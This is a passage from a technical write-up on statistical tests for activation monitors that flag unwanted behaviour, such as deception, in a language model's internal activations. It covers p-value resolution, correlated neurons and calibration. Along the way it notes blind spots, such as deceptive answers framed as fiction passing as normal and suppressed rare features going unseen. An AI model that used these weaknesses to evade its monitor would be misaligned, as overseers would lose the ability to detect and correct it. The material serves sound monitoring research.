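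Ties are common when a network rounds its activations or cuts them off at zero. The formula above counts a tied value as at least as extreme as the one being tested, which makes p-values too large and the test conservative. Rateike and colleagues instead draw the p-value at random from the range that the possible ranks of the tied value allow. This spreads the p-values for harmless inputs evenly, but the same activation vector may raise an alarm on one run and not on the next.

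### Coordinates that are usually zero

A monitor can also read the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, f the list of features and x̂ the reconstruction of x. The function σ typically sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and nonzero features. *Position* (2025) describes another version, which keeps the K largest features and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoders in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) have 82,944 features and a K of 64.

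If all these features were active equally often, each would be nonzero on one token in 1,296. A zero would have a p-value of 1, and any nonzero value would have a p-value below about 0.0008. Every harmless vector would contain exactly 64 of these small p-values, so counting them would provide no evidence. The evidence would have to come from how strongly the features are active and, in a real autoencoder, from whether unusually rare features are active. Breaking ties at random would spread the 82,880 zeros evenly over the larger p-values, adding noise but no information, so it is better to search only the small cut-offs.

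Such a feature also needs more reference data. In 100,000 reference tokens, it has only about 77 nonzero values, and a much rarer feature may have none. A feature that was never active in the reference data gets the smallest possible p-value the first time it is active, however weakly. If the unwanted behaviour suppresses a feature that is already nearly always zero, the monitor can't detect the change.

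### How many reference examples each test needs

An empirical p-value computed from B reference examples can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 4,096 neurons and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the Bonferroni test raises an alarm only if some neuron's p-value is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. That is impossible with fewer than about 4.1 million reference examples, however extreme the activation.

Higher criticism and Berk-Jones can use larger p-values. For 16 neurons with a shift of 2, the best cut-off for higher criticism is a reading of about 3.4. For Berk-Jones, a direct calculation from the expected counts gives a best cut-off of about 3.1 for a shift of 2 and about 3.7 for a shift of 3.

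| Test | p-value it has to resolve | Reference examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 0.00000024 | 4,100,000 |
| Bonferroni, 1% false-alarm rate | 0.0000024 | 410,000 |
| Higher criticism, 16 neurons shifted by 2 | 0.00034 | 3,000 |
| Berk-Jones, 16 neurons shifted by 2 | 0.00097 | 1,000 |
| Berk-Jones, 16 neurons shifted by 3 | 0.00011 | 9,300 |

The last three rows are bare minimums. With 3,000 examples, a neuron reaches the cut-off only if it exceeds its highest reference value, which varies a good deal by chance. A neuron with a shift of 2 exceeds that value about 7% of the time, but would exceed a known cut-off of 3.4 about 8% of the time. Ten times as many examples would remove nearly all of this difference.

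The example count for higher criticism also leaves out the smallest p-values, which give the plain form of the test most of its power at low false-alarm rates. To use those p-values, the plain form needs about as many examples as Bonferroni. With only 4,095 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/n, and the test behaves much like modified higher criticism. The operator should then recalculate the alarm threshold, because a single tiny p-value can no longer cause a false alarm.

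A few thousand long responses contain four million tokens, but the number of separate documents matters more than the number of tokens. Tokens from the same response resemble each other, and one odd document could supply a neuron's hundred highest values.

### Estimating the tail

An operator with fewer examples can fit a curve and read small p-values from it. The simplest choice is a bell curve with the neuron's reference mean and standard deviation. But Rateike and colleagues avoid such assumptions because activations in some layers can be highly skewed. Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025) note in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* that ordinary readings in real data often have heavier tails than a bell curve.

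If the p-values come from a normal distribution, a Bonferroni test on 4,096 neurons with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises an alarm when any neuron is about five standard deviations from its mean. A neuron with strongly skewed, exponentially distributed activations exceeds that threshold on 0.24% of harmless inputs, so one such neuron would more than triple the layer's false-alarm rate. Forty neurons with Laplace tails would raise it to about 1.7%.

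Skewness also causes false alarms in the sign-based tests of Arias-Castro and Wang. With the false-alarm rate set to 0.1%, the simplest one raises an alarm if the ten readings furthest from zero are all positive. If most neurons have a longer upper tail, this will happen often on harmless inputs.

*Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) shows that the way p-values are computed matters in practice. It analysed protein measurements, using negative controls, which are measurements with no real effect, as reference data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure picked out 240 results when the p-values came from a bell curve fitted to the controls, and 214 when it used empirical p-values from the same controls. The bell curve did not fit the controls very well.

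Averaging a neuron's readings over many tokens brings them closer to a bell curve. *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis* (Delaigle, Hall and Jin, 2010) studies Student's t statistic, which divides an average by its estimated standard error. The statistic is robust to heavy tails, and the paper shows that the bootstrap, which resamples the data to imitate chance variation, corrects for skewness even far out in the tail.

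Another option is to fit only the tail. Above a high level u, the tails of many distributions approach a generalised Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that a reading above u exceeds it by more than y is

(1 − ξy/σ)^(1/ξ)

A negative ξ gives a heavy tail, while a positive ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite point. As ξ approaches 0, the tail becomes exponential. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* gives simple estimates from the mean ȳ and variance s² of the amounts by which readings exceed u:

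σ = ȳ(ȳ²/s² + 1)/2

ξ = (ȳ²/s² − 1)/2

Geneticists use the same method when correcting for multiple tests requires very small p-values, as in *Fast identification of differential distributions in single-cell RNA-sequencing data with waddR*.

The fit is reliable only near the data. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 reference values and an exponential tail, so the true ξ is 0, and the operator fits the top 100 values. The estimate of ξ then has a standard error of about 0.1. For a reading with a true p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, an estimate of +0.1 makes the p-value 17 times too large, and an estimate of −0.1 makes it about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. At the higher criticism cut-off of 0.00034, the same errors change the p-value by only about a quarter. A fitted tail therefore suits higher criticism and Berk-Jones much better than Bonferroni.

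The operator could also standardise each neuron's values and pool them. With 1,000 examples of 4,096 neurons, the pool has 4.1 million values, enough for a Bonferroni test. The neurons don't all need the same distribution, because the pool gives the right expected number of small p-values across the layer. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (Efron, 2007) makes a similar point about false-discovery rates, which require the assumed distribution to be right only on average. But the highest values in the pool come mostly from heavy-tailed neurons, so a large shift in a light-tailed neuron may not get a small p-value.

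### Replacing readings with ranks

*Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials* (Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro, 2023) uses no reference data. Its test takes t measurements on each of n units and looks for a few units with unusually high readings. Each measurement can have its own unknown distribution, but that distribution must be the same for all ordinary units. In one application, drug manufacturing, the units are production batches and the measurements are different quality checks.

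The test ranks the units from 1 to n on each measurement and averages each unit's ranks. It then standardises these averages and counts how many exceed √(2q log n / t) for a range of values of q. Like higher criticism, it takes the largest standardised excess. If every reading is independent and no unit is unusual, all orderings are equally likely. The operator can therefore simulate the alarm threshold in advance from n and t alone, and the false-alarm rate never exceeds the stated rate.

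Using ranks discards the sizes of the readings but loses little power. For large n, if t grows faster than log n but slower than n, a detectable shift has to be only 2.3% larger than the theoretical minimum for bell-curve readings and 15% larger for exponential ones. With very heavy tails, ranks increase power, because a few huge readings from ordinary units can no longer dominate an average. Stoepker and colleagues simulated 1,000 units, three of them unusual, with seven measurements per unit. When the readings followed a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the rank test did much better than tests that averaged the raw readings.

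To apply this to a network, the monitor could treat neurons as units and tokens as measurements. But neurons don't share a distribution, so one whose activation is usually high would rank near the top on every token. The monitor would have to convert each activation into an empirical p-value from that neuron's own reference data before ranking the neurons on each token. The ranking would remove any change that affects all neurons alike on a given token. Ranking can't work on a single token, because the n neurons would always get the ranks 1 to n.

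If the monitor instead treats responses as units and neurons as measurements, each neuron can keep its own distribution, and the test looks for a few unusual responses in a batch. But averaging a response's ranks over the whole layer hides a signal confined to a few neurons. A shift of 2 in 16 of 4,096 neurons moves the average rank by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

### Sharing one reference set

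If neurons are independent and each has its own reference values, their p-values within one vector are independent too. P-values become dependent when the monitor compares several readings with the same list of reference values, as it does for one neuron over many tokens or for many neurons in one pool. If that list happens to contain too few high values, all the p-values computed from it tend to be too small.

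Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) worked out the size of this effect in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Conformal p-values are empirical p-values for any score that measures how unusual an input is. Two of them that share B reference values have a correlation of 1/(B + 2), and applying the same function to both leaves that correlation unchanged. The correlation is tiny, but k p-values form many pairs, so the variance of their sum is about 1 + k/B times what it would be if they were independent.

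Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, raises too many alarms when the p-values share a reference set. With three times as many p-values as reference values, a test with a stated false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5% on average, and 71.7% or more for the worst tenth of reference sets. Higher criticism and Berk-Jones have the same problem, because the variance of the number of p-values below any cut-off grows by the same factor. Bonferroni keeps its stated rate on average under any kind of dependence. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, used as an alarm, also keeps its stated rate on average, because p-values that share a reference set are always positively dependent.

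The effect is small when the reference set is large. For 500 tokens and 10,000 independent reference values, the variance grows by only 5%. But an operator may use one reference set for millions of responses, and any error in it affects all of them. Suppose the operator ranks each response's combined statistic among those of 10,000 harmless responses and allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The true rate then follows a Beta(10, 9,991) distribution across reference sets, by a result that Bates and colleagues use. It has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.157%.

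Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of reference sets. One version raises the smallest possible p-value from about 1/B to about 4.6/B, which makes the resolution problem worse.

Ranking the combined statistic against its values on harmless responses reserved for this step has a large advantage over relying on the neurons' p-values alone, because errors in those p-values then reduce power but do not distort the average false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 such responses, whereas Bonferroni needs four million examples for each neuron.

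### When the reference data don't match

All these guarantees assume that new harmless inputs come from the same source as the reference data. Suppose the reference data are in English and a user writes in Finnish. If the change of language moves a quarter of the 4,096 neurons up by half a standard deviation, about 94 more readings than usual exceed 1.5. That is an excess of 5.9 standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 for the signature in the running example. It is enough for Berk-Jones to raise an alarm at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and more reference data in English would not prevent it.

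The operator can keep separate reference sets for different languages, topics and tasks, but this leaves fewer examples in each. If 10,000 examples cover 20 contexts equally, each has 500, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, which is too large for the best cut-offs in the table. As a compromise, the operator can estimate each neuron's mean and standard deviation from the matching context and the shape of its tail from all 10,000 examples. This works if a change of context moves and stretches the distribution without changing its shape.

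Matching can also hide the behaviour that the monitor should detect. If the reference set for fiction contains stories with characters who lie, a deceptive answer written as a story may look normal. The operator must also decide what happens when no reference set fits.

### Learning what is normal from the vector itself

Efron's empirical null is a baseline distribution estimated from the readings under test. Most of these readings should be ordinary, so the method fits a bell curve to the central peak of their histogram. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* describes how Efron used the peak's centre and half-width to fit the curve.

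In genetic data, the fitted curve can differ substantially from the theoretical one. Efron found a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1 in an HIV study of 7,680 genes, while data from a prostate cancer study matched the theory closely. Tian and colleagues report 1.33 for a study of insulin sensitivity. If a layer's readings had that spread, about 50 of 4,096 would exceed 3 on harmless inputs, instead of the five or six the theoretical curve predicts. Correlation between neurons is one possible cause.

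The method can correct for a change of language. In the Finnish example, subtracting the mean of the 4,096 readings and dividing by their standard deviation reduces the excess above 1.5 from 5.9 standard deviations to less than 0.1. A sparse signature mostly survives, because a shift of 2 in 16 neurons shrinks only to about 1.8. But if the unwanted behaviour moved a quarter of the neurons by half a standard deviation, the correction would remove that shift too.

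Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, studied when a procedure that estimates the bell curve from the same data can match Benjamini–Hochberg with the true curve, both in power and in control of false discoveries. For a large number of readings n, this is possible if the number of shifted readings is well below n/log n, and impossible if it is well above. For 4,096 neurons, n/log n is about 490, so signatures of 16 or even 64 neurons should be small enough.

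When each unit has several measurements, Tian and colleagues avoid fitting a curve by splitting the measurements into two halves and averaging each half. The sum of the two averages is the test value, and their difference shows how much the sum would vary by chance, since a constant shift cancels out. For a monitor, the measurements could be a neuron's standardised readings on different tokens. Assuming the noise is symmetric and independent, the method picks out individual neurons while limiting the false-discovery rate. It can't correct for a change of language, which stays in the sum and cancels from the difference, just as a real signature does.

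## What do correlated neurons do to the false-alarm rate?

In the Finnish example, a change of language raised a quarter of the 4,096 neurons by half a standard deviation. If one harmless input in ten is in Finnish and the reference data include both languages, this shared shift becomes part of normal variation, and any two affected neurons have a correlation of about 0.02. A Berk-Jones test with the usual threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate would still raise an alarm on most of the Finnish inputs, or about 9% of all harmless inputs.

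Correlation doesn't change the average number of small p-values, but it makes them cluster. Most harmless vectors contain slightly fewer than expected, and a few contain far more. *Diverse correlation structures in gene expression data* (2007) reports an extreme case, in which the number of false positives averaged 6.2 but had a standard deviation of 82 and ranged from 0 to 1,939.

### The variance of the count

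Let N be the number of readings above a cut-off t, and let p be the chance that one ordinary reading exceeds it. The average of N is np whatever the correlations. Its variance is

Var(N) = n p(1 − p) + the sum, over all ordered pairs of neurons, of [P(both exceed t) − p²]

The first term is the binomial variance, which higher criticism and Berk-Jones take for granted. Under independence, the second term is zero.

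Suppose two readings follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. As ρ increases, the chance that both exceed t grows at a rate equal to their joint density at the point (t, t). Qiu also uses this identity. At ρ = 0 that density is φ(t)², where φ(t) is the height of a single reading's bell curve at t. Each pair with a small correlation therefore adds about ρφ(t)² to the variance.

The remaining terms come from a formula by Sun and Lin (2017), in *Set-Based Tests for Genetic Association Using the Generalized Berk-Jones Statistic*, which covers readings with any common mean. For one-sided p-values and a mean of zero, it reduces to

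Var(N) = n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) φ(t)² [ρ̄₁ + ρ̄₂ t²/2 + ρ̄₃ (t² − 1)²/6 + …]

where ρ̄ₖ is the average, over all pairs, of the k-th power of the correlation.

For n = 4,096 independent neurons and a cut-off of 2, the number of readings above the cut-off has a binomial variance of 91, which gives a standard deviation of 9.5. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of neurons adds about 499 to the variance, summed over 16.8 million ordered pairs, and raises the standard deviation to 24. The 16 shifted neurons of the running example add 7.6 readings above 2 on average. This is 0.8 standard deviations if the neurons are independent, but only 0.3 with this correlation.

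With two-sided p-values, the odd powers of the correlation cancel, because a negative correlation makes large readings, whatever their sign, coincide as often as a positive one of the same size does. The leading term for each pair becomes 2t²φ(t)²ρ̄₂, which depends on the root-mean-square correlation, √ρ̄₂. If √ρ̄₂ is 0.1, the standard deviation at a cut-off of 2 rises from 13 to 64.

| Cut-off | One-sided, independent | One-sided, every correlation 0.01 | Two-sided, independent | Two-sided, root-mean-square correlation 0.1 |
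|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 102 | 30 | 143 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 24 | 13 | 64 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Correlation matters much less at high cut-offs. Two modestly correlated readings are rarely both extreme, so the number of readings above the cut-off behaves almost as if the neurons were independent.

The average correlation alone can be misleading. If positive and negative correlations cancel but their root-mean-square is 0.1, the one-sided count above 2 still has a standard deviation of about 33. Strong correlations within small groups also increase the standard deviation more than the average suggests. If the layer consisted of 256 groups of 16 identical neurons, the average correlation would be only 0.004, but the standard deviation would be 38, four times the binomial value.

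Such groups resemble a case in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008), where each reading is almost the same as its neighbours over a long stretch. Higher criticism then behaves as if each stretch contained a single reading. The number of shifted readings has to grow by a factor equal to the length of the stretch to keep the same performance. Hall and Jin report that the main properties of higher criticism don't change when correlation extends only over short distances.

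An operator can measure both kinds of average on harmless vectors. The mean correlation ρ̄₁ can be calculated from the variance of the sum of all the standardised readings, which is n + n(n − 1)ρ̄₁. A mean correlation of 0.01 raises the sum's standard deviation from 64 to about 415. This makes a plain sum over the layer much less sensitive, because 256 neurons that each shift by 1 move it by 0.6 standard deviations instead of four. The root-mean-square correlation must be calculated from all 8.4 million distinct pairs and then corrected, because B independent examples produce chance correlations of about 1/√B even between unrelated neurons.

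The root-mean-square correlation also depends on how many directions the layer's activity uses. If the standardised readings varied equally in 100 directions instead of 4,096, the root-mean-square correlation would be about 0.1. With 1,000 directions it would be about 0.03, which would still raise the standard deviation of the two-sided count at a cut-off of 2 from 13 to about 22.

### Which tests raise too many alarms

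The simplest model of correlation has one shared factor V, which follows a standard bell curve and moves every neuron in the same direction:

X_i = √ρ V + √(1 − ρ) ε_i

Here the ε_i are independent, and every pair of neurons has correlation ρ. The table gives approximate false-alarm rates for 4,096 neurons in this model, by direct calculation, with thresholds that would give 0.1% under independence:

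| Test | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Higher criticism | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Modified higher criticism | 17% | 38% |
| Berk-Jones | 21% | 40% |

Even with a correlation of 0.001, the Berk-Jones test's false-alarm rate would be more than 1%. The false alarms come mainly from the largest cut-offs on p that the test searches, which are near 1/2. When V is 1 and ρ is 0.01, every reading rises by only 0.1, but this puts about 160 more neurons than usual above zero, an excess of five binomial standard deviations.

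Plain higher criticism avoids the rise in false alarms at ρ = 0.01 because its threshold is about 31, far above anything that such a small shared movement produces. The same high threshold made it insensitive to moderately sparse changes. Berk-Jones was the best choice for an operator who doesn't know m, but only when the neurons are independent.

Bonferroni never exceeds its stated rate, however the p-values depend on one another, provided each p-value is correct. The expected number of p-values below α/n is n × α/n = α, and the chance of finding at least one can't be larger than the expected number. If small p-values tend to occur together in the same vector, the true rate is lower than α. At a stated rate of 0.1%, the loss is small unless the correlations are strong. In the one-factor model, the true rate is about 0.05% when every correlation is 0.5 and about 0.002% when every one is 0.9.

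### Using the correct variance

Generalised higher criticism, which Barnett, Mukherjee and Lin developed for genetics, divides the excess at each cut-off by its true standard deviation. *An Omnibus Test for Detecting Multiple Phenotype Associations* gives the formula, which in the present notation is

GHC = the largest value, over cut-offs t, of (N(t) − n p(t)) / √Var(N(t))

where N(t) counts readings beyond t in either direction. The correction favours high cut-offs, where the variance has grown least. Its cost in sensitivity therefore depends on how sparse the change is. With one-sided counts and every correlation at 0.01, the best expected excess for 16 neurons with a shift of 2 falls only from 1.1 to 1.0 standard deviations. For 64 neurons with a shift of 1, it falls from about 1.0 to 0.5, because the evidence lies at lower cut-offs.

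Sun and Lin's generalised Berk-Jones test makes a similar correction to the likelihood ratio. Sun and Lin replace the binomial distribution with an extended beta-binomial, which has a second parameter, γ, for correlation. A count with this distribution has mean nλ and variance

nλ(1 − λ)[1 + (n − 1)γ/(1 + γ)]

The quantity γ/(1 + γ) is the average correlation between one neuron exceeding the cut-off and another doing so. In the two-sided example above, with a standard deviation of 64 at a cut-off of 2, it is only 0.005. When γ is zero, the distribution is binomial and the test becomes ordinary Berk-Jones.

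For each rank j up to n/2, the test puts the cut-off at the j-th largest reading, ignoring signs. If chance predicts fewer than j readings beyond that cut-off, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the common shift of all n neurons that would raise the expected count to j.
2. Use the pairwise correlations to compute the variance of the count with this shift and without it.
3. Fit one extended beta-binomial distribution to each pair of mean and variance.
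4. Divide the probability of a count of exactly j under the shift by its probability without the shift, and take the logarithm.

The test statistic is the largest of these logarithms. Computing the variances requires only the averages ρ̄ₖ, and Sun and Lin get good accuracy from the first ten terms of the series.

The fast exact methods for computing alarm thresholds require independent readings. For correlated readings, Sun and Lin go through the n limits on the sorted readings one at a time, and approximate the number of readings beyond each limit using only the number beyond the previous one. They checked the resulting false-alarm rates with 20 million simulations on sets of genetic variants. At a stated rate of 0.1%, the true rate was 0.092% for eight strongly correlated variants, 0.097% for eight weakly correlated ones, and 0.106% for more than 500 gene regions. At a stated rate of 0.001%,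 the true rate for the gene regions was 0.0015%.

In their power simulations, with 100 variants and a 1% false-alarm rate, the smallest-p-value test and generalised higher criticism did best when one to three variants had an effect. When the variants without an effect were independent, generalised Berk-Jones overtook them once between four and nine variants had an effect. When half of the variants without an effect had pairwise correlations of 0.3, and those with an effect were also correlated with one another, the first two tests kept their lead up to a higher number of variants with an effect. The ordinary Berk-Jones test, even with a corrected threshold, can be much worse. In a set where 75% of the variants had correlations of 0.3, its limits on the few smallest p-values were several orders of magnitude stricter than those of the other tests.

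These methods are harder to use on a network because their variance formula assumes that every pair of readings follows a joint bell curve, and skewed activations do not. One pass of the threshold calculation also involves roughly ten billion terms for 4,096 neurons. An operator can avoid both problems by measuring the standard deviation of the count at each cut-off directly on harmless vectors and dividing by that.

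### Combining p-values without knowing the correlations

Two other tests try to avoid the need for a correlation matrix. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, transform each p-value and average the results:

T = (1/n) × the sum, over all neurons, of tan(π(1/2 − p_i))

Under the global null, each term follows a Cauchy distribution. The average of n terms has the same distribution if they are independent or identical, so the formula for the combined p-value, 1/2 − arctan(T)/π, is exact in both of these extreme cases. Wilson (2019) proposed the other test in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*. It uses n divided by the sum of the 1/p_i.

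Between these extremes, both tests rely on an approximation that becomes more accurate as the false-alarm rate shrinks. The best-known proofs for the Cauchy test assume that each pair of underlying readings follows a joint bell curve and that n is fixed. Long, Li and colleagues loosened the first assumption in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (2021) and showed that six common families of joint distributions satisfy the looser version.

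The most general result so far is in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (Yang and Xue, 2026), which lets n grow and allows approximate p-values. The result requires each p-value to have a small relative error far out in the tail, so an error of 0.0001 is too large for a p-value of 0.0001. It also requires that two neurons almost never be extreme together.

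For bell-curve readings whose correlations never exceed ρ₀ in size, Yang and Xue turn the second condition into a limit on n. If n grows no faster than t^η, where t is the alarm threshold for T, it is enough that

ρ₀√(1 + 3η) + √(2(1 − ρ₀²)η) < 1

Even with ρ₀ = 0, η has to be below 1/2, so n can grow only more slowly than √t. Taken as a rough guide for one layer, 4,096 neurons would need a false-alarm rate below about 2 in 100 million. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and in simulations the approximation holds up much better. These are the true false-alarm rates that Yang and Xue found for 800 p-values, where the correlation between readings k places apart was 0.9^k or (−0.9)^k:

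| Test | Correlation | Stated 5% | Stated 1% | Stated 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 0.9^k | 6.1% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.9^k | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.11% |
| Fisher's method | 0.9^k | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Cauchy | (−0.9)^k | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Harmonic mean | (−0.9)^k | 9.3% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| Fisher's method | (−0.9)^k | 11% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Part of the harmonic mean's excess false alarms at 5% would occur even without correlation, because the average of 1/p_i tends to grow with log n even for independent p-values. This growth matters at a threshold of 20 but hardly at all at 1,000. *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, 2020) gives thresholds that allow for it under independence, and contrasts them with thresholds that hold for the worst possible dependence. The Cauchy test is conservative in the fourth row because very large p-values produce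 large negative terms, which cancel the positive ones. In a network, one neuron far below its mean could therefore hide another far above its own.

A shared factor causes more trouble at ordinary rates. Ota (2026), in *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, fixed the false-alarm rate and let n grow in the one-factor model. The usual threshold is then correct in the limit only if ρ(log n)³ tends to zero. If ρ stays fixed, T converges to a quantity that depends on V, and no single threshold works for every ρ. For 4,096 neurons and a stated rate of 5%, Ota's formula gives a true rate of about 5.3% when ρ is 0.01 and 13% when ρ is 0.1. He proposes keeping T and raising the threshold by an amount that depends on ρ. The monitor can estimate ρ from the spread of the readings in the vector. In his simulations, this kept the false-alarm rate at or below about 7.5% where the usual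 threshold gave more than 15%.

These tests are better suited to very low false-alarm rates, but there they offer little that Bonferroni doesn't. At a rate of 0.1%, the Cauchy threshold is 318, so the 4,096 terms must add up to about 1.3 million. A single p-value of 0.00000024, which is Bonferroni's limit, contributes that much, while a reading of 2 contributes only 14. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) cites a proof that the two approaches become equivalent as the rate shrinks, provided extreme p-values don't tend to occur together. Ota also finds that the Cauchy test has the same detection boundary as Bonferroni for sparse changes.

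Heavy-tailed combination tests gain power over Bonferroni when extreme p-values occur together, as they would if many neurons were near-copies of one another. The harmonic mean is then the safer choice. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) shows that, within a broad class of these tests, it is the only one whose false-alarm rate approaches the stated rate under every form of tail dependence as the stated rate shrinks.

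### Does dependence fade between neurons?

Qiu proved that when n is large, the largest standardised excess in higher criticism has the same distribution under dependence as under independence, provided the readings have a fixed order and their dependence fades exponentially with distance. The correlations of one reading with all the others must also have a finite sum as n grows, and none may come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. Under these conditions, the usual formula for the threshold still applies, and all the corrections above seem unnecessary.

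Neurons in a layer have no such order. Their numbering is arbitrary, so neuron 17 may be no more closely related to neuron 18 than to neuron 3,000. Renumbering them might help if correlations existed only within small groups, but no numbering helps if a single factor affects the whole layer. If every correlation is 0.01, each neuron's correlations with the others add up to 41, and the sum grows in proportion to n. The assumption is more plausible for one neuron's readings over successive tokens, which have an order.

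The theorem is also limited to cut-offs on p from (log n)^c/n to 1/(log n)^d, where c is above 8 and d is at least 1.5. For 4,096 neurons, the lower end is above 5,000, but a p-value can't exceed 1. The range contains no cut-offs until n reaches about 300 trillion. The law explains why correlation does little harm far out in the tail, but it can't be used to set an alarm threshold for a real layer.

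### Calibrating the whole statistic on held-out examples

The simplest remedy is to calibrate the combined statistic on harmless examples, without modelling the correlations. The operator first fixes every detail of the test, including the means, the standard deviations, the method for computing p-values and the cut-offs to search. The operator then runs the complete test on B harmless examples that played no part in those choices and stores the B values of the combined statistic. For a new input, the monitor ranks the combined statistic among these stored values to get an empirical p-value, just as it would for a single neuron's activation, and raises an alarm if that p-value is at most α.

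If the new input is harmless and exchangeable with the held-out examples, meaning that their order carries no information, the chance of an alarm is at most α. This holds however the neurons depend on one another, because the same correlations affect the held-out vectors and the new one. The bound also holds when activations are skewed, when the estimated means contain errors, and when p-values are dependent because they share a reference set.

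With 999 held-out examples, the fewest that allow a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises an alarm only when the statistic exceeds every stored value. The rate is 0.1% on average over possible held-out sets, but any one set has a 5% chance of giving a true rate above 0.3%.

Each example's neuron values must be kept together, because shuffling each neuron's values separately across inputs would produce artificial vectors with the right distribution for every neuron but no correlation between neurons. Donoho and Jin used this kind of shuffle on measurements of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients. It raised the p-value of their higher criticism score from about 0.00005, calculated from independent bell-curve readings, to about 0.01. Correlations between genes can't explain this 200-fold difference, since the shuffle destroyed them. Calibrating on real data can therefore matter a great deal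 even when correlations are left out, and a method that also preserved them might have changed the result again.

Tokens from the same response resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with tokens from other responses. If the monitor checks every token, the operator can take the largest value of the statistic over each response and rank those maxima instead. Each response then counts as one example, and the ranking accounts for both the repeated checks and the correlation between tokens. The held-out responses should have the same mix of lengths as those the monitor will check, since longer responses tend to have larger maxima.

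The guarantee covers harmless inputs as a whole, not each kind separately. In the opening example, the overall false-alarm rate will be 0.1%, but if 10% of the held-out inputs are in Finnish, nearly all the false alarms could fall on Finnish speakers, whose rate would then be close to 1%. If the share of Finnish inputs later doubled, the number of false alarms would roughly double too.

Calibration also can't restore the power lost to correlation. In the one-factor model with ρ = 0.01, calibrating on a held-out set would raise the Berk-Jones threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate from about 4.2 to about 16. A single neuron would then need to reach about 16 standard deviations to raise an alarm, compared with 5.6 before and 5.0 for Bonferroni. Sixteen neurons shifted by 3 standard deviations typically produce about six readings above 3.5 standard deviations, where chance predicts one. This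 gives a Berk-Jones score of only 3.5, so the calibrated test would almost never detect them.

The operator should therefore choose a statistic that correlation affects little, and calibrate it. One way is to count only readings above 3, where the standard deviation of the count is at most 1.3 times the binomial value in this model. Another is to divide each excess by its standard deviation on harmless vectors, as generalised higher criticism does using a standard deviation calculated from a formula. The operator should measure these standard deviations on different examples from those used for the final ranking.

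These adjustments only limit the damage from correlation. Hall and Jin (2010) point out in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* that standard higher criticism gives the same result whatever order the readings are in, so it can't use the pattern of correlations as evidence. A test that first whitens the readings can use that pattern.

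## Can correlation make the change easier to find?

Correlation lets a monitor predict part of each neuron's normal variation from the other neurons. Subtracting that part reduces the noise but leaves a shift in a few neurons almost unchanged.

In the one-factor model, where a shared factor V gives every pair of neurons correlation ρ, the average over 4,096 neurons is almost exactly √ρ V, because the neurons' own noise averages out. Subtracting this average from each neuron removes the shared noise and leaves the neuron's own noise, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ). The 16 shifted neurons of the running example raise the average by only 0.008, so subtracting it barely reduces their shift. If ρ is 0.5, the remaining standard deviation is 0.71, and dividing by it turns a shift of 2 into 2.8. The smallest detectable shift therefore falls by a factor of √2, from about 1.7 to 1.2.

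At ρ = 0.01, subtraction reduces the noise by only half a percent, but it also stops small p-values from clustering. This correlation had raised the Berk-Jones threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate to about 16, and subtraction brings it back down to about 4.2.

### Innovated higher criticism

Hall and Jin extended this idea to more general correlations. Let Σ be the matrix of correlations between all pairs of readings, which the method takes as known. Innovated higher criticism has three steps:

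1. Whiten the readings by multiplying them by a lower triangular matrix U for which UΣUᵀ is the identity matrix. Each new value is the part of a reading that the earlier readings don't predict, divided by its standard deviation.
2. Recombine the whitened values. Whitening turns one shifted reading into a cluster: a shift at least as large at its own position, and usually smaller ones just after it. A second matrix, built from the columns of U, adds up each cluster over at most b positions.
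3. Apply higher criticism to the results and divide the score by √(2b − 1), because recombining makes nearby values correlated again.

If each reading has a correlation of 0.4 with each of its two neighbours and none with the rest, whitening increases a shift in a single reading by about 12%. Recombining the whitened readings brings the total increase to 29%.

If b is as large as n, the result for each reading is its difference from the best linear prediction based on all the others, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. A lone shift of μ becomes

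μ√(Σ⁻¹)_ii = μ/√(1 − R²)

where (Σ⁻¹)_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse correlation matrix, and R² is the share of reading i's normal variance that the others predict. If they predict three quarters of it, the shift doubles.

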